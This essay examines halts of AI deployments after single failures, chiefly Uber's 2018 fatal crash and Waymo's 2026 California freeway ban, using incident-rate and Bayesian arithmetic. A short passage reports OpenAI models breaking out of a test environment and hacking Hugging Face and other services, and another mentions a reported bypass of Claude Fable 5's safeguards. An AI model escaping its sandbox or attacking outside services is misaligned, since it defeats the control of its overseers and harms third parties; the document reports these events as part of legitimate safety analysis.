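# When one high-profile failure halts an AI deployment, and whether the reaction fits the evidence

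## What it means to halt a deployment, and the cases compared

Companies and governments sometimes halt an AI system after one publicized failure and sometimes keep one running through many, and the strength of their reaction does not simply depend on how much harm the failure did. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman in Arizona. *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Back on the Road for Further Testing* (Sherman, 2018) reported that the company's road tests had stopped for nine months. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into a construction closure, and another had tried to get around police who were slowing traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua,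 2026) reported the company's statement that these incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Waymo also reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance.

Beside that record the Californian order looks harsh. It may still have been right, but seeing why takes some vocabulary.

### Incidents and rates

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system, in use or under test, causes harm, nearly causes it, or breaks a rule meant to prevent it. The death in Arizona and the attempt to pass the police were both incidents. A *near miss* is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. The three cars on U.S. Route 101, for example, hit nobody, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman who described the zones that Waymo's cars kept entering as places where "construction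 workers, vehicles and equipment are present".

A count of incidents is of little use unless it is divided by *exposure*, the amount of use over which they happened. Exposure might be measured in requests answered for a chatbot, and it is measured in miles for cars. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. A growing fleet can have more crashes every year even if each mile gets safer, so Waymo asks readers to look at rates.

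Dividing failures by exposure gives a *base rate*, which is how often a kind of failure happens per unit of exposure, either for the system or for whatever it replaces. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against the company's estimate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a difference of 841 crashes over the whole distance. In an outside check, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Its study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The general claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers is therefore well supported. But Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, the roads in dispute, and the injury-crash rate doesn't measure how often the cars drive into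 construction sites.

When most of these companies have a failure in the news, the public can't work out how often their cars crash. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 crashes of Cruise vehicles that a person would probably have reported to the police, but could not turn that number into a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems, works without mileage by comparing the mix of crash types with the mix among human drivers. This method can show which crashes are typical of driverless cars, but not how frequent they are.

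Software also fails differently from people. Cars that run the same program will tend to misread the same traffic cones, while one driver's misreading tells you little about the next driver. A *common-mode failure* is a fault that every copy of a system shares, so failures occur together rather than independently, and a near miss caused by such a fault is evidence about the whole fleet. Three Waymo cars in one closure on one day look very much like this kind of failure. Waymo had already recalled its fleet after similar events, and Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* attributed the trouble to software that failed to recognise construction zones or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

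*Salience* is how strongly an incident holds attention, regardless of what it shows about risk. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a video of a highway patrol officer swerving in front of a Waymo car to slow it down spread widely before the DMV's order became public. The DMV's spokesman also mentioned that event, but he cited the construction zones, which produced no such video, as the basis for the order.

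### Five features of a halt

A *halt* is any stop to a deployment, from a short pause to a permanent withdrawal. Halts differ in who orders them, the event or finding that causes them (the *trigger*), how much of the deployment they cover (the *scope*), how long they last, and what the operator must show or change before the system may return (the *exit condition*).

Most of these appear on a single page in the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), which concerns General Motors' robotaxi company. The department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with no time limit, but left its permit for testing with a safety driver in place. It gave Cruise a list of steps to complete before it could apply to have the suspended permits back. The statement lists legal grounds, including that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, but omits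 the trigger, a crash three weeks earlier in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. An official text may therefore give the stated reason for a halt without mentioning the event that triggered it.

A halt can also be wider than the government's order. California's authority ends at the state line, but Waymo chose to stop driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them, in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department used export controls to bar the AI company Anthropic from providing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its newest models, to any foreign national, including those inside the United States and foreign members of Anthropic's own staff (Fortune, 2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had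 no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A judgment of the government should therefore rest on what it ordered, even though the loss to users depends on everything the company stopped.

The length of a halt is hard to state because systems tend to return in stages. Uber's cars returned to Pittsburgh in December 2018, after Pennsylvania gave permission, but only in daylight and dry weather, at no more than 25 miles per hour, with two employees in front and no passengers. Mythos 5 returned for some American organisations on 26 June, and Fable 5 for the general public on 1 July. Cruise's suspension had no set end, and according to a later paper from the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the company "has lost both" driverless permits.

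In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services that Fortune (2026) could not name. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, the date of OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The halt stopped training rather than a public service, which makes this the most awkward case to include, but it belongs with the others because OpenAI intended to deploy the models.

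The cases differ most in what must happen before the halt ends. The DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no timeline. OpenAI set its own condition, which is that smaller training runs must first provide more evidence that the models behave as intended and that the safeguards work. The government had not published its order on Fable 5, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted, and the letter Anthropic received gave no details of the security concern. The controls ended after Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique that had alarmed officials. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Without a published condition, outsiders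 have no good way to tell whether a halt ended because the risk fell or because the two sides made a deal.

The table sets out the main cases. City robots are a group of small withdrawals with little in common beyond their scope.

| Case | Who ordered it | Trigger | Scope | Length | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Uber | Death of one pedestrian | Self-driving road tests | Nine months | Pennsylvania's permission, then tight limits on speed, weather and staffing |
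| Cruise, 2023 | California DMV | Crash that injured a pedestrian, and Cruise's account of it | Driverless testing and deployment in California | No set time | Steps on the DMV's list, to its satisfaction |
| City police and delivery robots | City authorities | Differs by city | One city's robots | Differs by city | Differs by city |
| Waymo, November 2026 | California DMV; Waymo itself in other states | Three cars in a construction closure; one car at a police traffic break | Driverless freeway trips, not surface streets | From 11 November, no end date | Proof that the cars handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards |
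| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | U.S. Commerce Department | Report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Foreign nationals in the order; all users in practice | 12 June to 1 July; some Mythos 5 users from 26 June | None public |
| OpenAI's training pause, 2026 | OpenAI | Models' break-out and hacking in July; later, signs of critical cyberattack ability in a coming model | Reinforcement learning on its latest models; the largest planned run | Two weeks; largest run still on hold on 18 August | Evidence of aligned behaviour and of working safeguards |

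### Two questions inside "overreaction"

Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the June 2026 federal limits on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) an overreaction, in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS carried. He accepted that the risks were real, but complained that officials had been dismissive of them, had therefore hired no experts and done no preparation, and were now improvising.

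Anthropic's main objection was nearly the reverse. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that other public models could already find the software flaws in question, so the finding was no sign of a new danger. Besides disputing what to believe about the danger, the company made an argument about what to do, saying that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, new frontier models would essentially stop coming out. You could accept this second argument and still find the reported bypass quite worrying.

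People who call a reaction an overreaction can therefore mean that the public's belief about a risk does not fit the evidence, or that the action does not fit the belief and the stakes. In a *calibrated reaction*, the beliefs match the evidence, and the action is in proportion to those beliefs and to the harm that could come from being wrong either way. People can get one of these right without the other. For example, someone who thinks that Waymo's cars injure more people per mile than human drivers do is mistaken, at least about surface streets, even if that person would never ask for a ban.

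Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, questions both how well Waymo's record measures its safety and whether robotaxis are safe enough to expand. He told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so many of the recorded miles may come from a rather different car. Better data could settle that doubt. He also said that if robotaxis are to expand, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer". Crash statistics can't refute this, because it is a view about how much risk people should accept from a machine. Waymo makes the same distinction on its data page, where it leaves the question of whether the cars are "safe enough" to a separate assessment before release.

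A halt can be right even when the system is probably safe. Suppose a fleet with Waymo's surface-street record drives a million miles in two weeks. If it stopped and its riders covered the same distance with average human drivers, the two rates above imply about three extra injury crashes. Now suppose an incident leaves a one-in-five chance that the latest software update has a serious fault, which would cause 30 extra injury crashes over those two weeks, and engineers need the two weeks to find out. Continuing to drive would lead to six extra crashes on average (a fifth of 30), compared with three if the fleet stopped, so the operator should stop even though the update is probably fine.

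Four times out of five, the engineers will find no fault, and the halt will seem unnecessary in hindsight even though it was not a mistake. If the chance of a fault were below about one in ten, the fleet should keep driving. If the operator stopped for three months on the same evidence, the halt would lead to about 20 extra injury crashes, nearly all of them after the engineers had determined whether there was a fault.

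## Uber in 2018 and what one death says about a failure rate

The one-in-five chance of a fault in that example was invented, but after a real crash someone has to estimate it. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, the public had only one death and about three million miles of driving to base an estimate on. One death is weak evidence of a failure rate. Federal investigators learned much more from the car's records.

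### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's sensors and software was driving itself around an 11.2-mile test loop in Tempe, Arizona. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if needed. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour, and she died at the scene. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

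The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet ahead, which left plenty of room to stop. But the software failed to predict her path. It first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "unknown object" and "vehicle" before arriving at "bicycle" with 2.6 seconds left. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was moving across the road. It predicted instead that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

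The software did not calculate that she was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking in such emergencies, because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently when they didn't need to. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no alert sounded when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. It no longer could, so with 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown.

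Volvo builds its own automatic emergency braking into the XC90. Uber's engineers set it to switch off whenever their software was driving, because the two radar systems used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one command over another. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle in 20 ways. The simulated car missed her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an obvious interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scene with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

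The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. Video from inside the car shows her looking down for about a third of the time it was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The agency named her inattention as the probable cause, but most of its criticism was for her employer. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Some employees had objected on safety grounds, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018). Cruise kept two operators per car (Fortune,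 2019). Uber's supervisors rarely used the in-car cameras to check on operators, even though their few checks caught 18 people breaking the phone rule in less than a year. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, a problem researchers call automation complacency, and Uber had done little about it.

The NTSB also listed two contributing factors outside the company. Herzberg had crossed the road illegally, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and Arizona had hardly supervised the testing. The state did not require companies that kept a person in the car to apply or submit a safety plan.

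### Nine months in 2018, a weekend in 2017

Uber stopped its road tests the next day at every site, including Toronto. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state a week later. Uber let its California permit lapse at the end of March and closed the Tempe operation in May.

When testing resumed in Pittsburgh on 20 December, Uber, which had once run more than 200 cars, sent out a few on a one-mile loop near its offices. Uber now kept Volvo's emergency braking on and had removed the one-second delay, and its software kept its tracking history and allowed for jaywalkers. Each car had a second employee in front and a new camera that alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Pennsylvania had written its testing guidance during the halt, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had heavily influenced it. Applying for the state's permit was voluntary,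 so Uber chose to accept part of the condition for ending its halt.

Eleven months later the cars were still on the one-mile loop. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles. The division had never returned to its earlier scale, but it had also been losing a great deal of money, so the crash alone doesn't explain the sale.

Uber had suspended testing once before. In March 2017 a driver in Tempe turned left in front of one of its cars, and the collision tipped the Uber onto its side. The company stopped tests in three cities for a weekend, as FreightWaves' *It's happened* reported a year later. The police found that Uber's car was not at fault, according to Morris, and testing resumed.

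Both times, Uber stopped before anyone knew much about the cause. The length of the halt depended on what people learned afterwards, and in 2017 they found that another driver was to blame and that there was nothing obvious to fix. This approach is reasonable if the early verdict is sound, but early verdicts about Uber's cars were not very reliable. When some of the cars ran red lights in San Francisco in December 2016, the company blamed a human driver, and two months later it emerged that the software was responsible. Legal fault is also a narrow test, because a car can have the right of way in a collision that a careful driver would have avoided.

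### One death in three million miles

Calculating a death rate from the Tempe crash requires knowing how far Uber's cars had driven. They had covered a million miles by the first anniversary of the company's Pittsburgh rides (Transport Topics, *Uber’s Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles*) and two million by the time of its deal with NVIDIA (Intelligent Transport, *Uber has chosen NVIDIA technology for self-driving vehicles*). Streetsblog USA (2018) gave the pace as a million miles every 100 days. That is consistent with the total of about three million miles at the time of the crash, reported in Streetsblog USA's *Car Companies Failed at Regulating Themselves* (2018). The article compared this with one death for every 86 million miles of human driving, or 1.16 per 100 million.

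At the human rate of one death per 86 million miles, three million miles should produce about 0.035 deaths. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare and independent events, the chance of no deaths is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number. With *m* at 0.035, the chance of at least one death is 1 − e^(−0.035), or 3.4%. So if Uber's cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, a death this early was unlikely but not extraordinary.

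A 95% interval gives the range of rates reasonably compatible with the data. At the lower end, the chance of one or more deaths is only 2.5%, which corresponds to 0.025 expected deaths. At the upper end, the chance of one death or none is only 2.5%, which corresponds to 5.57 expected deaths. Dividing both by three million miles gives 0.84 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles, so Uber's cars might have been anywhere from slightly safer than human drivers to 160 times as dangerous.

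The human rate falls just inside that range because the interval allows for a 2.5% error at each end, and 3.4% is more than 2.5%. Many researchers, though, would treat a 3.4% chance as small enough to reject the human rate. The conclusion is weak because it depends on which convention is used.

It is more useful to compare how well different fatality rates explain the death. If Uber's cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, the expected number of deaths in three million miles would be 0.35, and the chance of exactly one would be 0.35 × e^(−0.35), or about 25%. If they were as safe as human drivers, the chance would be 3.4%. One death is therefore about 7 times as likely at ten times the human rate as at the human rate. The best-fitting rate is one death every three million miles, which is 29 times the human rate, and even that makes one death only 11 times as likely. This count alone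 can't provide stronger evidence than that against human-level safety.

Your beliefs after the death should depend on what you believed before it. Someone who thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the cars were ten times worse, and otherwise took them to be equal, should have moved to about 45%. Someone who started at even odds should have moved to 88%. The death is much stronger evidence against the view that the cars were ten times safer, favouring "ten times worse" over it by about 70 to 1.

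At the time, people both overstated and understated what one death showed. In *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Bishop (2018) wrote that the data ruled out human-level safety with 99.998% confidence. He was replying to Brian Smith, who suspected that a single death was too small a number to support any comparison. You can reproduce Bishop's figure by calculating the chance of two or more deaths in 485,000 miles, the distance Smith had mentioned, which driverless cars covered in California in 2017. But there was one death, and Uber had driven six times as far. With those inputs, the same calculation gives 96.6%, a much weaker result. Smith's doubt also went too far, because odds of 7 to 1 are still useful evidence.

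FreightWaves wrote that autonomous vehicles were "by and large, already safer" than human-driven ones, because Tesla's Autopilot had gone 130 million miles before its first death. One death in 130 million miles is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 0.02 to 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles, and the top of that range is nearly four times the human rate. Autopilot was also a different kind of system, which relied on a person to take over whenever it fell short.

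### Does the comparison hold up?

The national average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Brookings cites an estimate by Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths. If self-driving cars ought to match an unimpaired driver, Uber's record looks worse, and it looks worse still if you count only pedestrians, who make up about a sixth of Americans killed on the roads. But people would pick that category only because they already know the victim was a pedestrian. If the car had killed a cyclist, they would have counted cyclists instead. Uber also kept its Tempe tests off highways, while the national figure includes highway driving.

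These calculations use Uber's miles because Uber had the death. Several dozen companies were developing self-driving cars, and Waymo (2017) had reported four million miles on public roads by November 2017. One of these companies was going to have the first death, and people would then have done the same calculation with that company's miles. Sightline Institute (2018) instead pooled the whole industry's 15 million test miles and concluded that there was a "16 percent chance" that the cars were as safe as human drivers and had been unlucky.

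The 16 per cent figure is calculated correctly but misdescribed. It is the chance of at least one death in 15 million miles if the cars are as safe as human drivers. The chance that they are that safe also depends on how likely it seemed beforehand. If the cars were initially judged equally likely to be as safe as human drivers or ten times worse, the pooled record puts the chance that they are as safe at about 32 per cent.

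| What the calculation uses | Human miles per death | Test miles | Chance of at least one death at the human rate | Odds for "ten times worse" over "equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All road deaths, Uber's miles | 86 million | 3 million | 3.4% | 7.3 to 1 |
| The same, if Uber had driven less | 86 million | 2 million | 2.3% | 8.1 to 1 |
| Unimpaired drivers only | 200 million | 3 million | 1.5% | 8.7 to 1 |
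| Pedestrian deaths only | About 520 million | 3 million | 0.6% | 9.5 to 1 |
| All road deaths, the whole industry's miles | 86 million | 15 million | 16% | 2.1 to 1 |

Using a different human benchmark changes the odds only a little, but pooling the companies' miles changes them a lot. Whether to pool depends on the question. If it is about self-driving cars in general, 15 million miles is the right exposure, and one death over that distance is almost no evidence about their failure rate. If it is about Uber's cars, Uber's own miles are the right ones to use, because another company's uneventful driving with different software is little evidence about Uber's.

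The human operator is a bigger problem for the comparison, because Uber's three million miles reflect the performance of software and a person together. In the months before the crash, Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per human intervention, while Waymo's averaged about 5,600 in California, according to New York Times reporting summarised by 12News. At one intervention every 13 miles, people would have stepped in some 230,000 times over three million miles. Most of those interventions probably prevented nothing serious, and companies count them differently, so the gap between Uber and Waymo is only a rough guide. Even so, it is better evidence about Uber's software than the death is. Internal documents leaked in March 2017, well before Herzberg died, had already shown that Uber's operators had to take over unusually often.

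According to the headline of Techdirt's *Pedestrian Deaths By Car In Phoenix Area Last Week*, cars had killed 11 pedestrians around Phoenix that week, and only one of the cars was a self-driving Uber. That is a fair complaint about which deaths get into the news, but it is a poor comparison of risk because it leaves out how many miles each group drove. Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe, and human drivers covered vastly more of the area's miles.

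### How many miles would prove safety

The same arithmetic shows how far a fleet must drive before its record can prove that it is safe. RAND, an American research institute, calculated this in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a fleet has never killed anyone. To claim with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers, it must have driven so far that human drivers would have had only a 5% chance of killing no one. That distance is about 275 million miles, over which three deaths would be expected at the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it. To measure a death rate like the human one to within 20%, a fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles. RAND's *When Will We Know Self-Driving Cars Are Safe?* (2016) called the requirement "an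 astronomical number of miles".

The human death rate has hardly changed since the crash (1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*), but Waymo alone has now driven 271 million driverless miles, about 90 times as far as Uber had driven at the time. That is close to the 275 million miles that RAND's easiest test requires. However, the test allows no deaths, and a single one raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. In January, Zipper (2026) still treated the question as open in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*.

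Injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles in RAND's figures, so a fleet that injured nobody could pass the equivalent test in under four million miles. This is why favourable comparisons of Waymo with human drivers are based mainly on injury crashes.

### What the investigation added

In 2018 nobody could wait for data from hundreds of millions of miles of driving before deciding whether Uber's cars should return to the road, and the existing crash statistics were falsely reassuring. Uber's records showed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months. Another vehicle had run into Uber's in 33 of them, and Uber's car had struck something in only two. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. These figures gave little reason to suspect that the software could lose track of a person walking across the road.

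First impressions at the scene were also unreliable. Tempe's police chief said the day after the crash that any driver, human or automated, would have had difficulty avoiding it. In May, Fortune (2018) reported the NTSB's preliminary findings that the sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact and that the automatic braking was disabled. In June, with the death count still at one, the police called the crash "entirely avoidable".

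Beliefs moved this far because the investigators found causes that did not depend on luck. One death in three million miles might have been bad luck, but the delay before emergency braking was designed into the system and was present even on runs when nothing went wrong. All of Uber's Volvos used the same system, so this was a common-mode failure, and it was right to halt the fleet in every city. The operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, so the next dangerous encounter was probably not far off. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the sequence of events "was predictable except for the exact time and place".

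Hindsight probably explains some of the harsher language about Uber's "safety culture". Investigators who examine a company closely after a death will always find something, and the NTSB did not examine Waymo or Cruise for comparison, so their files might have looked bad too. But an engineer could have recognised the braking delay and the discarded tracking history as dangerous before anyone was hurt, and some of Uber's own employees had objected when the company switched to a single operator.

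An investigation can also take account of repairs much sooner than a death count can. Once Uber had rewritten the software, its three million miles had been driven by a system that no longer existed. When Uber reran the crash in simulation, its September 2018 version identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That is modest evidence, because the engineers had been studying this crash for months and the next one might be quite different. But it didn't require the 275 million laps of the one-mile loop in Pittsburgh that RAND's easiest test would have taken.

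The nine-month halt was not excessive, given the faults the investigation found. The fleet had carried no passengers since November 2017, so the halt deprived no one of a ride. It delayed the development of a system that still needed a lot of work.

Arizona's response is harder to defend because the state suspended Uber without changing its rules. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, any other developer could still test in Arizona as Uber had on the night of the crash, with a single operator and no safety plan for the state to review.

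## Waymo on freeways in 2026 and the fault that a good average hides

Uber's three million miles were too few to show how dangerous its software was. By 2026 Waymo had driven enough miles to measure its overall crash rate fairly well, and the rate was low. But that rate could not show that the cars would drive into freeway construction zones, because those zones made up a tiny part of the driving and had almost no effect on the average.

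### From the first freeway rides to the November order

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, the first American company to do so, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.

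On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) gives the account of Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone on Highway 101 that month in a car that "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

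These dates come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety. On 8 June, the company decided to recall all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The software missed some construction zones altogether. It also sometimes gave so much priority to avoiding other hazards that a car might detect the cones and still drive between them.

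For the recall, Waymo installed a software update across the fleet between 16 and 29 June. The update was meant to make the cars better at recognising construction zones, give those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slow a car down if it seemed to be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures earlier and let remote staff help more. According to the filing, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, but the public service returned gradually from late July, around the time Holt (2026) published *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

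The three cars entered the closure on U.S. 101, near Burlingame, on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, two Highway Patrol cars were weaving across the lanes to hold traffic back while a crew cleared debris. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* that a Waymo tried to pass them in the fast lane, then tried to get around an officer who swerved to stop it. The human drivers all stayed behind the police. Dnistran writes in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* that this incident was unrelated to the state's order, but the DMV's spokesman told KQED that it contributed to the order.

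The 11 November order restricted Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. Waymo began its own pause in other states the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), but it kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows the department to restrict a permit immediately. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime. A slower procedure lets a company get its hearing before the order takes effect. The DMV apparently used the immediate procedure, since it referred to an "imminent hazard" and its restriction applied at once.

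### What Waymo's safety record measures

According to Sataua, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmark and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, in addition to its 82% reduction in injury crashes.

Waymo builds its human benchmark from crashes reported to the police and estimates of the miles people drove in the areas it serves. It raises the human injury count to allow for unreported crashes, and weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are sensible but debatable, and the first makes Waymo look better. Still, Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles were more than five times too high.

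An outside check by IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, which makes an error of that size unlikely. However, its data end in 2024, before the public could take a driverless Waymo on a freeway, and Waymo's own benchmark excludes freeways. Neither comparison can establish how safe the cars are on the roads that the DMV closed to them.

Reimer's objection that software changes weaken old miles as evidence is especially strong here. Waymo's record ends in June, and the company installed its freeway repair in the second half of that month. Nearly all the miles were therefore driven before the repair and can't show whether it works.

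The objection is weaker for ordinary city driving. Most of the miles behind Waymo's 82% figure were driven after the period IIHS studied, with newer software, yet the two results are almost the same. The match is partly luck because the methods differ, but the results would probably have differed more if updates often made the cars much safer or much more dangerous.

### How a low average can include a high rate

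An overall crash rate is an average of the rates in each situation, weighted by how much of the driving takes place there. If a share *w* of a fleet's miles is in construction zones, then:

overall rate = *w* × (rate in construction zones) + (1 − *w*) × (rate everywhere else)

When *w* is very small, the crash rate in construction zones can be very high without changing the overall rate much. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 is in a freeway construction zone, where the cars have 377 injury crashes per million miles, 100 times the human average. Everywhere else they have Waymo's actual rate of 0.67. The construction zones add 377 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.04, which raises the overall rate to 0.71. Waymo could still advertise 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82%.

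Over 271 million miles, this would add about ten injury crashes to roughly 182. Chance alone would often move a total of that size up or down by about 13, so nobody could find the fault by looking at the total.

The real fault was even harder to see in the crash statistics, because a car that drives through a closure and hits nobody adds nothing to the injury rate. To measure it, you would need to divide the number of times the cars entered closures by the number of construction zones they encountered. Waymo's recall report lists 13 entries but doesn't include the number of zones encountered or how often human drivers make the same mistake.

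Even without a rate, the dates are informative, because all 13 entries fell on just three days. If 13 drivers had each made an independent mistake at some point in the six months after freeway rides began, you would expect the mistakes to fall on 12 or 13 different days. A common-mode failure produces this kind of clustering. The software misinterprets some layout of signs and cones, and every Waymo that arrives before someone intervenes is likely to make the same error.

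### Whether the repair had failed

The DMV said the November entries happened despite the corrective actions Waymo had taken after May. Three cars entered one closure, which is stronger evidence against the repair if you treat the entries as three failures rather than one.

In an example with invented numbers, a fleet enters closures four times a month on average before a repair, and a successful repair would cut that to 0.4. If the entries are independent, the Poisson distribution puts the chance of three or more in a month at 0.8% after a successful repair and 76% after a useless one. Three or more entries would therefore be about 96 times as likely if the repair was useless as if it was successful.

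But three cars that run the same program and meet the same cones on the same day are closer to a single mistake made three times. If they count as one event, the chance of at least one event in a month is 33% if the repair worked and 98% if it did nothing, so the evidence against the repair shrinks to about 3 to 1. Someone who began 80% confident in the repair should drop to 4% if the three entries were independent, but only to 57% if they were one event.

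This correction should also apply to the period before the repair, since those entries came in groups too. If we count days instead of cars, Waymo's recall report lists three bad days in about six months, or one every two months. Public rides returned in late July, a little over three months before 5 November. With no improvement, we would expect about 1.6 bad days in that time, and the DMV named one.

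The weeks without a bad day are evidence that the repair worked, so the fair comparison uses the chance of exactly one bad day. That chance is 32% if the repair did nothing and 14% if it prevented nine bad days in ten, so the result is about 2.4 times as likely if the repair did nothing. The estimate is crude because Waymo had restricted its freeway driving for part of the spring, and the service area and amount of roadwork changed over the year. Still, the count by itself is weak evidence that the repair did nothing.

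| What is counted | Chance if the repair cut the rate tenfold | Chance if it did nothing | Odds in favour of "did nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more independent entries in a month (invented rates) | 0.8% | 76% | 96 to 1 |
| At least one event in a month (invented rates) | 33% | 98% | 3 to 1 |
| Exactly one bad day from late July to 5 November (rate from the recall report) | 14% | 32% | 2.4 to 1 |

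Waymo's history of repairs is a better reason for doubt. Less than a month after its April measures, seven cars drove into construction in the Bay Area. In May it recalled 3,791 robotaxis that could drive into flooded roads, a problem an earlier patch had failed to fix, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. In November, as Dnistran reports, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's software fix for cars that passed stopped school buses. With that record, 80% confidence in a new repair would have been too high. Someone who started at even odds and applied the 2.4 to 1 ratio would end up about 70% sure that the June repair had done nothing.

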